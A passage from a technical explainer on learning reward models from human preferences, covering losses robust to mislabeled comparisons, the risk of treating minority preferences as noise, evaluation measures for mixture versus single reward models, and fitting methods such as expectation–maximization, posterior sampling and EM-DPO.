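The weight error also combines the two experts' errors within each run. If the single model matches one expert perfectly, the errors average 0 for that expert and 16 for the other. If it settles on the midpoint, they average 4 each, so the total is 8 instead of 16, even though the midpoint matches neither expert's weights. A designer who wants at least one expert to get exactly the right robot would prefer the first result, but the total doesn't show whether it occurred.

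### Outlier labels

An outlier label, unlike an outlier run, is a single answer that fits badly with the rest of the data, such as a mistaken click. Myers and colleagues' simulated experts followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, so mislabeled data did not cause the rise in the mean.

The usual training loss for a comparison is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen option's reward minus the rejected one's. When the current model gives the rejected option a much higher reward, $\Delta$ is very negative and the loss is almost equal to $|\Delta|$. The loss is 0.13 at $\Delta=2$, 2.13 at $\Delta=-2$ and 10.00 at $\Delta=-10$. It therefore grows about linearly for large mistakes, while the weight error grows with the square of the distance.

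The slope of the loss determines how strongly each answer affects the model during training. Its size is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which is close to 0 for answers the model already expects and approaches 1 for badly misranked ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, point out that mislabeled pairs are often badly misranked, so the answers most likely to be mistakes have the most influence. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that in direct preference optimization the influence of a flipped label has an upper limit but never fades to zero, however implausible the label becomes.

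Random mistakes tend to make the estimated rewards too small. In the shelf example, one mistaken click among 20 otherwise unanimous answers lowers the estimate from infinity to 2.94. Outlier labels therefore tend to counteract the overshooting that probably produced the outlier runs.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measures this shrinkage in reward models trained on HH-RLHF with randomly swapped labels. Halving the average gap between chosen and rejected responses took 16% wrong labels for a small model (DeBERTa, 86 million parameters) and 33% for a larger one (Gemma-2-2B). Accuracy on pairs did not fall at the same rate, probably because the gap can shrink without changing which response scores higher. For example, a response that people choose 90% of the time leads by 2.2 points. Flipping 16% of the labels at random reduces its share to 77% and its lead to 1.2 points.

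### Losses that limit the damage

Bukharin and colleagues' method, R³M, gives each answer $i$ its own correction $\delta_i$, which the training procedure adds to $\Delta_i$. The correction lets the model explain a strange answer without changing the rewards. To stop the model from explaining away everything, the loss includes a penalty proportional to the size of the correction:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta_i+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|.$$

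For given rewards, the best correction is $\max\{\log(1/\lambda-1)-\Delta_i,\,0\}$, so the method adds very little computation. Training alternates between setting the corrections and updating the rewards. R³M caps every answer's pull on the rewards at $\lambda$. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.2, the threshold $\log(1/\lambda-1)$ is 1.39. Every answer to which the model gives a probability below 0.8 then receives a correction that raises that probability to 0.8, which makes the answer's pull exactly 0.2.

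Wang and colleagues start instead from the assumption that a fraction $\eta$ of the labels has been flipped at random. They work out how flipping distorts the choice probabilities and build the distortion into the loss:

$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

With $a=0$ this is the ordinary loss. With a positive $a$, the loss cannot exceed $-\log a$, and the pull of a misranked answer approaches zero as the misranking gets worse. The table compares the pulls for $\lambda=0.2$ and for $a=0.25$, which corresponds to 20% flipped labels.

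| Lead of the chosen option ($\Delta$) | Ordinary loss | R³M | Loss of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Fujisawa and colleagues get a similar fading effect by multiplying each answer's influence by a power of the probability the model gives it. Statisticians call an influence that rises and then returns to zero "redescending". But if the model is confidently wrong early in training, the answers that would correct it may have almost no influence.

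Bukharin and colleagues also give a theorem that if $s$ of the $n$ answers are corrupted, the mean squared error in the estimated reward differences is at most of order $(s+d)/n$, where $d$ is the number of rewards to estimate. So corruption does little harm as long as $s$ is not much larger than $d$. But the theorem assumes a penalty so high that every correction equals zero. In their average loss, a correction of one unit adds a penalty of $1/n$ and always lowers the rest of the loss by less than that. R³M is then the same as ordinary maximum likelihood, so the theorem bounds the harm from a few bad labels but doesn't show that R³M reduces it.

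The evidence for R³M therefore comes from experiments. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on three movement tasks, with labels computed from the true reward and then corrupted in three ways at three levels each. R³M had a higher average return than the ordinary loss in 26 of the 27 settings, although the spread between runs was often large. In the harshest test, they flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest true differences. With about 6% of the labels flipped in the HalfCheetah task, the robot trained with the ordinary loss achieved 94% of the return from training on the true reward, and the one trained with R³M achieved 90%. With 25% flipped, R³M did better, but both robots more or less failed, achieving 21% with R³M and 9% with the ordinary loss.

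They also applied R³M to direct preference optimization with Meta's Llama-2 7B language model, with the human labels unchanged. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet compared the responses to 800 prompts per task with those of the model before preference training. The win rate rose from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. With 800 prompts, each rate has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, so the gains are encouraging but not overwhelming.

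Wang and colleagues' tests involve more noise. They had each reward model pick the best of 20 responses and asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to compare that pick with the language model's default response. The table shows how often the pick won after they flipped some of the labels at random.

| Model and task | Loss | No extra flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | Ordinary | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
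| | Wang and colleagues | 82.8% | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | Ordinary | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| | Wang and colleagues | 67.6% | 61.8% | 58.2% |

The improvement is large at 40%, where the ordinary reward model for dialogue picked responses that were worse than the default. But random flips are the kind of error the loss assumes, so this is a favorable test. The smaller gains in the first column are probably a better guide to ordinary datasets.

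### Mistakes and minorities

When people have different preferences, these methods can treat a minority's answer as a mistake. Wang and colleagues assume that every comparison has one correct answer, which a perfect annotator would always give. Suppose that 70% of people sincerely prefer response A to response B and 30% prefer B. An ordinary single model learns that A wins with probability 0.70. With $a=0.25$, Wang and colleagues' loss is lowest when that probability is 0.83. If the designer assumes that 30% or more of the labels are flipped, the predicted probability rises to 1, as if everybody preferred A.

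Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the noise does no harm, and they recommend choosing $a$ high enough to cover it. That advice is sound if the disagreement is noise, but if people's preferences really differ, a high $a$ removes the minority's preferences from the model entirely. A model trained with the ordinary loss at least reflects that some people disagree.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong depend heavily on the method. R³M gave nonzero corrections to 1.2% of the answers in the HH dialogue data, while Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the labels in the same dataset are contaminated. When they flipped 40% of the labels themselves as a test, they estimated 24% with their method's default setting and 41% with another.

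To check the answers that R³M had flagged, Bukharin and colleagues asked Claude 3 whether it agreed with the human labels. It agreed less often on these than on other answers. We would expect this if the flagged answers were mistakes, but also if they came from people with unusual tastes.

Fujisawa and colleagues found that many of the examples their method had removed involved harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse, where both responses gave the information anyway. Annotators ranked such pairs inconsistently. Carelessness may be part of the reason, but the dataset's two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness, can also rank such a pair in opposite ways. Some of the 25% may therefore be labeled correctly by a different standard. Removing these examples improved the win rates of all the methods tested, as judged by GPT-4. But a single judge applies a single standard, so the win rates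 would not show whether the cleaned data had lost one side of a real disagreement.

Repeated answers from the same person can help distinguish misclicks from different preferences. Someone who misclicks will usually agree with the majority on the next similar question, while someone with different preferences will keep disagreeing in the same direction.

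## Which other measures are used to compare the two kinds of model?

The weight error can be calculated only in simulations, because nobody knows a real person's true reward weights. Myers and colleagues used log-likelihood when differing numbers of components made the weight error unusable. The alternatives need different kinds of data.

| Measure | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Weight error | True reward weights (simulation only) |
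| Reward earned by a trained policy | The true reward function (simulation only), or people or a judge model to rate the results |
| Held-out log-likelihood | Ordinary comparisons or rankings |
| Pairwise accuracy, overall | Ordinary comparisons or rankings |
| Calibration error | Ordinary comparisons, ideally with several answers per pair |
| Accuracy by group and worst-group accuracy | A group label for every test answer |
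| Clustering accuracy | A group label for every test answer |
| Accuracy of the best component | A label for the group or criterion behind each test answer |
| Area under the curve | Whatever the plotted measure needs |

### A population split 90 to 10

Suppose 90% of annotators choose a long answer, A, over a short one, B, 95% of the time, and the other 10% choose B 95% of the time. A wins 86% of the comparisons, so a single model learns a probability of 0.86. Without information about who is answering, a mixture that has recovered both groups and their sizes perfectly also predicts 0.86, so the two models score the same on any measure of prediction.

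Now suppose a clue, such as the wording of the prompt, points to the person's true group 80% of the time. The mixture can combine this clue with the sizes of the groups. The majority is so large that even when the clue points to the minority, the person belongs to the majority with probability 0.69. The mixture then predicts A with probability 0.67, compared with 0.93 when the clue points to the majority. Alternatively, the mixture can use only the component that the clue points to, which predicts A with probability 0.95 for the majority and 0.05 for the minority.

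| Measure | Single model | Mixture that weighs the clue | Mixture that trusts the clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood per answer | −0.405 | −0.360 | −0.729 |
| Accuracy for the majority | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| Accuracy for the minority | 5% | 5% | 77% |
| Accuracy weighted by group size | 86% | 86% | 77% |
| Accuracy with equal weights | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

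The mixture that weighs the clue has the best log-likelihood, but its accuracy is the same as the single model's because it still predicts A every time. The mixture that trusts the clue has the worst log-likelihood and the lowest overall accuracy, but it is the only one of the three that helps the minority. The single model has higher accuracy than the trusting mixture if the majority gets more than 80% of the weight in the average, and lower accuracy if it gets less. The right weight can't be determined from the data because it depends on whom the system should serve.

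### How these measures can mislead

Held-out log-likelihood gives a high score to a model that is confident and right, and heavily penalizes one that is confident and wrong. The trusting mixture loses 3.0 each time someone gives an answer to which it assigned a 5% probability, and only 0.05 when it is right, so it does worse than a coin flip, which scores −0.693. Scores are comparable only on the same test questions, because the scale depends on the question. A random guess at the order of six items, for example, scores −6.58. In their user studies, Myers and colleagues set aside ten random ranking questions to measure held-out log-likelihood.

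Pairwise accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the option that the person chose. It ignores confidence, so predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. It is also limited when people disagree. If they split 60:40 on a pair, a model that doesn't know who is answering can't predict more than 60% of their answers correctly.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies, which is 5% for the single model in the example. It reveals when a model does badly for a small group, but by this measure a coin flip, at 50%, beats the single model. It is also noisy when there are many small groups. If a model is truly 80% accurate for each of 12 groups, and each group supplies 25 test answers, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 67%.

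Calibration error measures the difference between predicted probabilities and how often people choose the option. Researchers usually sort predictions into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and average the gaps. The single model's error is zero because A wins 86% of the time, as predicted. But the model also predicts 86% for the minority, who choose A only 5% of the time. A model that has learned nothing and always predicts 0.5 is also perfectly calibrated if the two options appear in random order.

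The area under the curve summarizes how a measure changes as answers accumulate. Myers and colleagues used it to compare random questions with questions chosen to be informative, because both should eventually reach the same performance. In their banana study with real users, the two methods had similar log-likelihoods after 15 rankings, but the informative questions led to faster learning, as measured by the area under the curve. In simulations of the same task, informative questions did significantly better than random ones on the area under the log-likelihood curve but not on the area under the weight-error curve.

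The area under the curve also depends on how many questions the curve covers. Suppose a single model's log-likelihood stays at −0.50, while a mixture's rises steadily from −0.69 to −0.40 over 20 questions and then levels off. The single model has the better average over the first 20 questions, −0.50 against about −0.55, but the mixture's average over 60 questions is better, at −0.45.

### Pairs on which people disagree

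Accuracy has to fall when people disagree, so a better test is whether a model predicts the share of people who prefer each option. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this on 150 pairs of responses from six datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the predictions of a widely used single reward model.

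| Type of prompt | Correlation | Average error in the share |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer (44 pairs) | 0.802 | 0.163 |
| Several correct answers (106 pairs) | 0.572 | 0.263 |
| One correct answer, unfamiliar datasets (10 pairs) | 0.694 | 0.202 |
| Several correct answers, unfamiliar datasets (34 pairs) | 0.251 | 0.281 |

The first two rows also include the unfamiliar datasets, which the model had not trained on. The model seems to predict worse on subjective prompts, since the correlation drops and the average error rises. A drop in correlation alone could mean only that the true shares vary less. However, the samples are small, and the shares are three people's guesses about a population rather than votes from that population.

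Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, had several real answers for each pair. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and their preferences diverged on 24% of the pairs. A single reward model trained on the combined ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner. It still scored them 1.34 points apart when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

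Another measure of how well a model spots controversy is the probability that it is less decisive about a controversial pair than about one annotators agree on. Random guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, another dataset with several annotators per pair, a Bradley–Terry model scored 0.458, while a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward scored 0.615. Their pairwise accuracies were almost the same, at 66.3% and 66.4%, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

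### Benchmarks built around different preferences

Most benchmarks for reward models assume that one response is better for everyone. Zhou and Li (2026) built a benchmark, *RMGAP*, in which the best response depends on the request. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 prompts, differing in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a new prompt for which that response was the most suitable of the four. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a different response from a request to explain it to teenagers at a workshop. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases.

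Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models on three measures. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model scores the right response highest of the four. Consistency is how often it ranks the four responses identically for all three wordings. The table compares two of the strongest models with a scorer that ignores the prompt and always ranks the same four responses in the same order.

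| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion), asked to rank the responses | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Scorer that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

Each of the two real models scores higher in one of the first two columns, but these differences are too small to matter. The difference in consistency is large, but consistency is only useful alongside accuracy, because a scorer that ignores what the user wants gets a perfect consistency score.

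*RMGAP* shows that current reward models often miss preferences that users have stated. It does not directly compare single models with mixtures, because a single model could get every item right by reading the prompt properly. Mixtures address a different problem, which is that people give different answers to the same prompt. *RMGAP*'s prompts and responses are also synthetic, and real users may express their preferences less clearly.

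*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on pairs of responses written by a language model. For each of 2,830 users' questions, one response met the user's personal criteria and the other avoided them. Without any information about the user, the best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the one that met the criteria 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject area. If the responses differed only in personal taste, it should have scored about 50%.

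Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal criteria and what people like in general. Differences in quality may also contribute, since human raters scored the rejected responses 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. A model can therefore do fairly well on this benchmark by predicting what most people like.

### The reward earned by a trained policy

A policy is the rule a robot or language model uses to choose what to do. Designers ultimately care how well the policy performs, and small errors in a reward model can matter a lot if training steers the policy toward them.

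In the 90:10 example, each person's favorite answer is worth 2.94 points and the other is worth zero. A policy trained on the single model always gives answer A, which earns 2.94 from the majority and nothing from the minority, or 2.65 on average. The policy that follows the clue earns 2.36 from each group. The mixture therefore scores lower than the single model on average reward but higher on the minority's reward.

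In their moon lander simulation, Myers and colleagues trained a policy on each component's estimated reward and scored it with the true reward. They didn't do this on the real robot because training there would have been infeasible and unsafe. They matched policies to experts with the Hungarian algorithm, which amounts to assuming that each user gets the right policy. That is reasonable for their purpose, comparing two ways of fitting a mixture, but it would favor the mixture in a comparison with a single model. In the 90:10 example, the mixture would score 2.94 with every user.

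The true reward is unknown for real users, so researchers rely on ratings. Ma and colleagues used reward models to select the best of several responses and to train language models, then rated the results. Their benchmark predicted these ratings better than earlier personal benchmarks. However, they rated the results with the same kind of personal criteria they had used to build the benchmark, which probably made its predictions more accurate.

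### Clustering accuracy

Clustering accuracy is the share of test answers that a mixture assigns to the right group. As with the weight error, researchers first match components to groups, here choosing the matching that gives the highest accuracy. This raises the score even when the assignments are random, to about 59% on average with two equally large groups and 20 test answers. Unequal groups are a bigger problem. In the 90:10 example, putting everyone in one group scores 90%, while following the clue scores only 80%.

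High clustering accuracy can also come from something other than preferences. Li and colleagues report 57.1% on Persona, a dataset with 12 demographic profiles in which each test item is a single comparison. A comparison has only two outcomes, so for any given pair, a method that uses only the answer can assign people to at most two profiles. If the profiles are equally common and compare the same pairs, accuracy from answers alone cannot exceed 2/12, or about 17%. The remaining accuracy presumably comes from prompts or responses that differ between profiles.

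### Choosing the best component on the test data

Some papers test every component on each group or criterion and report the highest accuracy. This shows whether the mixture contains a suitable component, but a deployed system also has to identify that component. In the 90:10 example, the best component for each group is 95% accurate, while the mixture that relies on the clue is 77% accurate.

*MiCRo* reports both kinds of result for HelpSteer2 and RPR, two datasets with labels for criteria such as clarity and humor. The router in the table is a small network that sets the mixing weights based on a description of what the user wants.

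| Average accuracy | RPR | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.659 | 0.763 |
| Mixture with its router | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| Best component for each criterion | 0.921 | 0.811 |

With the router, the mixture's lead over the single model falls from 0.26 to 0.16 on RPR and from 0.05 to 0.02 on HelpSteer2. On HelpSteer2, the best components of a simpler mixture with fixed weights average about 0.80, which is above the single model, but the mixture as a whole scores 0.760, slightly below the single model.

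Part of the mixture's advantage comes from picking its best component for each criterion. On RPR, the single model is right less than half the time on three of the nine criteria, including 33% of the time on scientific rigor. Adding a copy of it with all the scores reversed and picking the better of the two for each criterion would raise the average accuracy from 0.66 to 0.72, although the copy has learned nothing new. Choosing components on separate data avoids most of this problem. For example, *MiCRo*'s router learned from 50 labeled training examples per criterion.

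### Letting the answer choose the component

An evaluation can also overstate how well a mixture predicts an answer if the mixture has already used that answer. Given an answer, a mixture can calculate each component's responsibility, which is the probability that the answer came from that component. This is legitimate for working out who gave the answer, but not for predicting it.

In the 90:10 example, an answer of A most likely comes from the majority and an answer of B from the minority (0.1 × 0.95 is more than 0.9 × 0.05). If the tester assigns each answer to its most likely component and then uses that component to predict the same answer, every prediction is correct. The measured accuracy is therefore 100%, although even someone who knew each person's true group could achieve only 95%.

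The test that Li and colleagues describe appears to have this problem. They use the fitted mixture to infer the group behind each test ranking, with a formula that includes the ranking itself, and then predict the same ranking with that group's component. On Persona, their method scores 76.4%, compared with 57.7% for a single model. Other mixtures score only 50% to 53%, which is surprisingly low if the test ranking was also used to select among 12 components for them, so the leak may have been smaller in practice than the description suggests.

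A fair test infers the component from information other than the answer being predicted, such as the person's earlier answers. If each person in the 90:10 example stays in one group, two earlier choices of B raise the probability that a person is in the minority from 10% to 98%. The mixture can then predict B for that person's third comparison.

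## How is a mixture reward model fitted?

The standard method for fitting a mixture is expectation–maximization (EM). It starts from a guess, then alternates between working out each person's group from their answers and estimating each group's rewards. It alternates because either step would be easy if the other were already done.

### Expectation–maximization

The expectation step, or E-step, calculates the responsibilities. If annotator $i$ has given the answers $x_{i1}, x_{i2}, \dots$, component $m$'s responsibility for that annotator is

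$$\gamma_{im}=\frac{\alpha_m\prod_j P_m(x_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\alpha_l\prod_j P_l(x_{ij})}.$$

Suppose two components have equal mixing weights and an annotator has given three answers. The first component assigns these answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the second assigns them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.504 and 0.12, so the first component's responsibility is 0.504/0.624, or 0.81. It would be 0.9/1.3, or 0.69, after the first answer alone, and 0.78 after the first two.

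None of these answers is strong evidence by itself, but together they are more informative because one person gave all three. If nobody had recorded who gave each answer, the E-step would have to treat the answers separately, and the three responsibilities would be 0.69, 0.62 and 0.54.

The maximization step, or M-step, updates the parameters. Each new mixing weight is the average of that component's responsibilities over the $n$ annotators, and each component's new reward weights maximize a log-likelihood in which every annotator counts in proportion to responsibility:

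$$\alpha_m\leftarrow\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma_{im},\qquad w_m\leftarrow\arg\max_{w}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma_{im}\sum_j\log P(x_{ij}\mid w).$$

Suppose the first component's responsibilities for three annotators are 0.81, 0.30 and 0.10. Its new mixing weight is 1.21/3, or 0.40. One question compared the bottom shelf with the top one, and the first two annotators chose the bottom. Based on that question alone, the first component's new probability of preferring the bottom shelf is 1.11/1.21, or 0.92. For the second component, it is 0.89/1.79, or 0.50. The next E-step uses these new values, and the cycle repeats until the estimates stop changing.

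A full cycle never lowers the likelihood. For any set of nonnegative numbers $\gamma_m$ that add up to 1,

$$\log\sum_m \alpha_m P_m \;\ge\; \sum_m \gamma_m\log\frac{\alpha_m P_m}{\gamma_m},$$

and the two sides are equal when the $\gamma_m$ are the responsibilities. The E-step therefore raises the right side until it touches the left. The M-step then raises the right side further, and the left side has to rise at least as much.

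For rankings, the M-step is the slow part because the Plackett–Luce likelihood has no simple formula for its maximum. In *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Nguyen and Zhang (2023) break each ranking into a series of choices and build a random walk over the items. The walk moves from one item to another more often if the second item beat the first in choices with high responsibility. The share of time the walk spends at each item gives a new estimate of the exponential of that item's reward, and repeating the procedure leads to the exact maximum of the weighted likelihood.

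On rankings of 25 films, the whole fit took about an hour, compared with more than 17 hours for an older exact method. Both had a held-out log-likelihood of −49.19. A method that replaces the ranking likelihood with one for pairs took about 40 minutes but had a lower log-likelihood of −50.10.

### Hard assignment

The responsibilities above are a soft assignment, since each annotator counts partly toward every component. Hard assignment puts each annotator entirely in one component. The algorithm that Chakraborty and colleagues use for MaxMin-RLHF does this by assigning each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's answers together. It then trains each reward model on the data from its assigned annotators and repeats the two steps.

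The algorithm was tested on three datasets, each with 60 simulated training users split evenly between two groups. After the fourth iteration, every user was in the right cluster. The test was fairly easy, because GPT-4 simulated the users from distinct instructions and the algorithm was given the correct number of groups.

Hard assignment is simple and suits large language models because each answer trains only one reward model, but it discards uncertainty about the assignment. In the example with three annotators, the first annotator would go to the first component and the other two to the second. The first component would then have only one answer about the bottom and top shelves, so maximum likelihood would make the difference in reward infinite, whereas soft assignment gave a probability of 0.92.

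Chakraborty and colleagues' rule also ignores the mixing weights. Suppose the better-fitting component for the earlier annotator, whose answers have probabilities of 0.504 and 0.12, has a mixing weight of only 0.1. Its responsibility is then 0.32, so the annotator more likely belongs to the larger group, but the hard rule would still put them in the smaller one.

These differences matter less when each person answers many questions. If each of 32 answers is 1.2 times as probable under the first component as under the second, the combined odds are about 340 to 1. With equal mixing weights, the first component's responsibility is 0.997, and soft and hard assignment give nearly the same result.

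When the groups are harder to tell apart, the evidence favors soft assignment. Nguyen and Zhang compared their method with a version that draws one component at random for each ranking, using the responsibilities as probabilities. The random draws gave significantly worse estimates on simulated data and also did worse on film rankings. Nguyen and Zhang suspect that the added randomness led to a poor solution. For mixtures of normal distributions, *Convergence and Optimality of the EM Algorithm Under Multi-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) proves that soft assignment reaches the best possible error rate under milder conditions than earlier work needed for a hard-assignment algorithm. Reward models are a different case, but soft assignment has this advantage because it keeps the uncertainty about each assignment, and that reason applies to them too.

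*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a compromise, a "leaky" EM that assigns each data point to one cluster but also gives it a small fixed weight in all the others. With a leak of zero, this is ordinary hard assignment. A positive leak stabilizes small clusters, which would otherwise have very little data to train on.

### Sampling from a posterior

EM produces one set of parameters, which can be misleading after only a few rankings. Myers and colleagues instead keep a probability distribution over all the parameters. They start with the prior from which they also drew their simulated experts: standard normal reward weights and uniform mixing weights. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the rankings received so far gives the posterior, up to a constant:

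$$p(w,\alpha\mid \text{data})\;\propto\; p(w)\,p(\alpha)\prod_{t}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m P_m(x^{(t)}).$$

The posterior's normalizing constant is too hard to calculate, but the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm can draw samples without it. The algorithm starts at some set of parameters and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior, and accepts one that halves the posterior half the time. After enough steps, the resulting chain of parameter sets visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

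A chain can need a very large number of steps to sample a mixture's posterior well, because the posterior has several separate peaks and a chain rarely crosses the valleys between them. Myers and colleagues therefore run 100 chains of 200 steps and keep only the last state of each. They illustrated the benefit with two components, each with one reward weight, and two contradictory answers, one preferring 50 to −50 and the other the reverse. One component should have a positive weight and the other a negative one, but either can be the positive one, so the posterior has two equal peaks. Given the same total of 2,000 steps, 100 short chains covered the peaks much more evenly than one long chain did. The drawback is that the number of short chains ending at each peak depends partly on where they started.

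Nguyen and Zhang compared their EM algorithm with a different Bayesian method for Plackett–Luce mixtures. On simulated data, the Bayesian estimates were slightly better, especially with little data, but took far longer to compute. The extra computation makes sense in robotics, where a person may provide only 15 rankings and each one takes effort.

### Choosing informative queries

The posterior also helps with choosing the next question. Myers and colleagues pick the query $Q$ whose answer $x$ is expected to reveal the most about the parameters $\theta$. This information gain is

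$$I = H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[P(x\mid Q,\theta)]\big)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(P(x\mid Q,\theta))\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain an answer is. The first term is large when the algorithm can't predict the answer. The second is small when each plausible set of parameters makes a confident prediction.

Suppose the posterior contains two equally plausible sets of parameters. For one query, the first set gives option A a probability of 0.95 and the second set gives it 0.05. The average prediction is 0.5, and the information gain is 0.693 − 0.199, or 0.49. For another query, both sets give option A a probability of 0.5, perhaps because the two options are almost identical. The average prediction is again 0.5, but the information gain is zero because either answer would leave the two sets equally plausible.

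An older criterion, volume removal, depends only on the average predictions, so it gives these two queries the same score. Myers and colleagues point out that it can select queries comparing very similar trajectories, where the person is as unsure of the answer as the robot is.

A query with six trajectories has 720 possible rankings, so the method estimates the information gain from the 100 posterior samples. It then searches for a good query by repeatedly swapping one trajectory for another. It plans only one query ahead, and the paper notes that the resulting queries can be far from the best sequence in unfavorable cases.

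The table shows roughly how much less data the informative queries needed to reach the same final log-likelihood.

| Test | Compared with random queries | Compared with volume removal |
|---|---|---|
| Moon lander (LunarLander), simulated experts | 35% | 60% |
| Banana task (Fetch robot), simulated experts | 25% | 25% |
| Moon lander, 24 participants | 35% | Not tested |
| Banana task, 13 pairs of participants | 10% | Not tested |

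In the moon lander study with real people, 9 or 10 rankings from informative queries worked as well as 15 from random ones. In the banana study, informative queries saved 10%, or one or two rankings. Myers and colleagues explain that this task was easier, with few differences between the trajectories, so random queries did almost as well by the end. Informative queries are worth using when people's time is the main constraint, but the number of rankings they save depends heavily on the task.

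### Gradient training with weights that depend on the prompt

*MiCRo* trains a mixture of reward models by gradient descent, like an ordinary neural network. It keeps an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters fixed and adds several small linear layers, called heads, each of which is one component. The router sets the mixing weights $f_k(x)$ from the prompt $x$. For a chosen response $a_w$ and a rejected response $a_l$, the loss is

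$$-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,a_w)-r_k(x,a_l)\big).$$

This does much the same as soft EM. Differentiating the loss shows that each answer changes head $k$ in proportion to $\gamma_k(1-p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the probability the head assigns to the answer and $\gamma_k$ is the head's responsibility for it. If two heads have equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to an answer, their responsibilities are 0.69 and 0.31, and the answer changes them in proportion to 0.07 and 0.18. The answer probably belongs to the first head, but the second changes more because the first already predicts the answer well. *MiCRo*'s loss also treats each comparison separately, so it can't combine several answers from one person as the EM example did.

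To prevent one head from getting nearly all the weight, the training loss includes a penalty of $0.5\sum_k f_k(x)\log f_k(x)$, which is lowest when all the weights are equal. The penalty is strong. With ten heads, as in the experiment on the RPR dataset, moving from equal weights to a single head adds 1.15 per answer to the loss, while replacing a coin flip with a perfect prediction lowers it by only 0.69. The penalty keeps all the heads in training, but it also pushes the weights toward equality when the real groups are unequal, so the weights from this stage are poor estimates of how common each preference is.

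A second stage adjusts the router with a small set of labeled examples, each with a description of what the user wants. The heads stay fixed, and the Hedge algorithm gives each one a new target weight:

$$\omega_k\;\propto\; f_k(x,c)\,e^{-L_k/\tau},\qquad L_k=-\log p_k,$$

where $c$ is the description and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. The router then learns to predict the target weights from the prompt and the description, so it can also choose weights for a new user who supplies a description but no labeled comparisons. Accuracy leveled off at around 50 examples per attribute, or 450 in total for RPR and 250 for HelpSteer2.

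When $\tau=1$, the Hedge formula is exactly the E-step, because $e^{-L_k}=p_k$. *MiCRo* uses a temperature of 0.001 for HelpSteer2 and 0.0001 for RPR, which makes the targets almost completely hard. At 0.001, if two heads start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.71 and 0.70 to an answer, the first head's target weight is more than a million times the second's. Each target is therefore very sensitive to small differences between heads. The router smooths out the targets by learning from many examples, which is one reason it needs more than a handful.

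### Fitting policies directly

A designer who wants a separate language model for each group can skip the reward models. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine EM with direct preference optimization in a method called EM-DPO. It relies on the fact that a policy trained with DPO implies a reward. If $\pi_k$ is the policy for group $k$ and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the language model before preference training, the implied reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is, up to a constant for each prompt,

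$$r_k(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The E-step puts these rewards into the choice model and calculates each annotator's responsibilities from all of that person's answers. The M-step averages the responsibilities to get the mixing weights. It then trains each policy with DPO, weighting each annotator's answers by that annotator's responsibility for the policy. The output is a set of policies and each annotator's responsibilities. The method also accepts choices among three or more responses, which affects whether the groups can be recovered.

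The setting $\beta$ determines how decisive the implied preferences are. Chidambaram and colleagues include it in their derivation but leave it out of their printed algorithm, and they set it to 0.1 in training. If the logarithms for two responses differ by 5, the probability of choosing the better one is 0.62 with $\beta=0.1$ and 0.99 without $\beta$. Leaving it out of the E-step would therefore make the assignments much closer to all-or-nothing.

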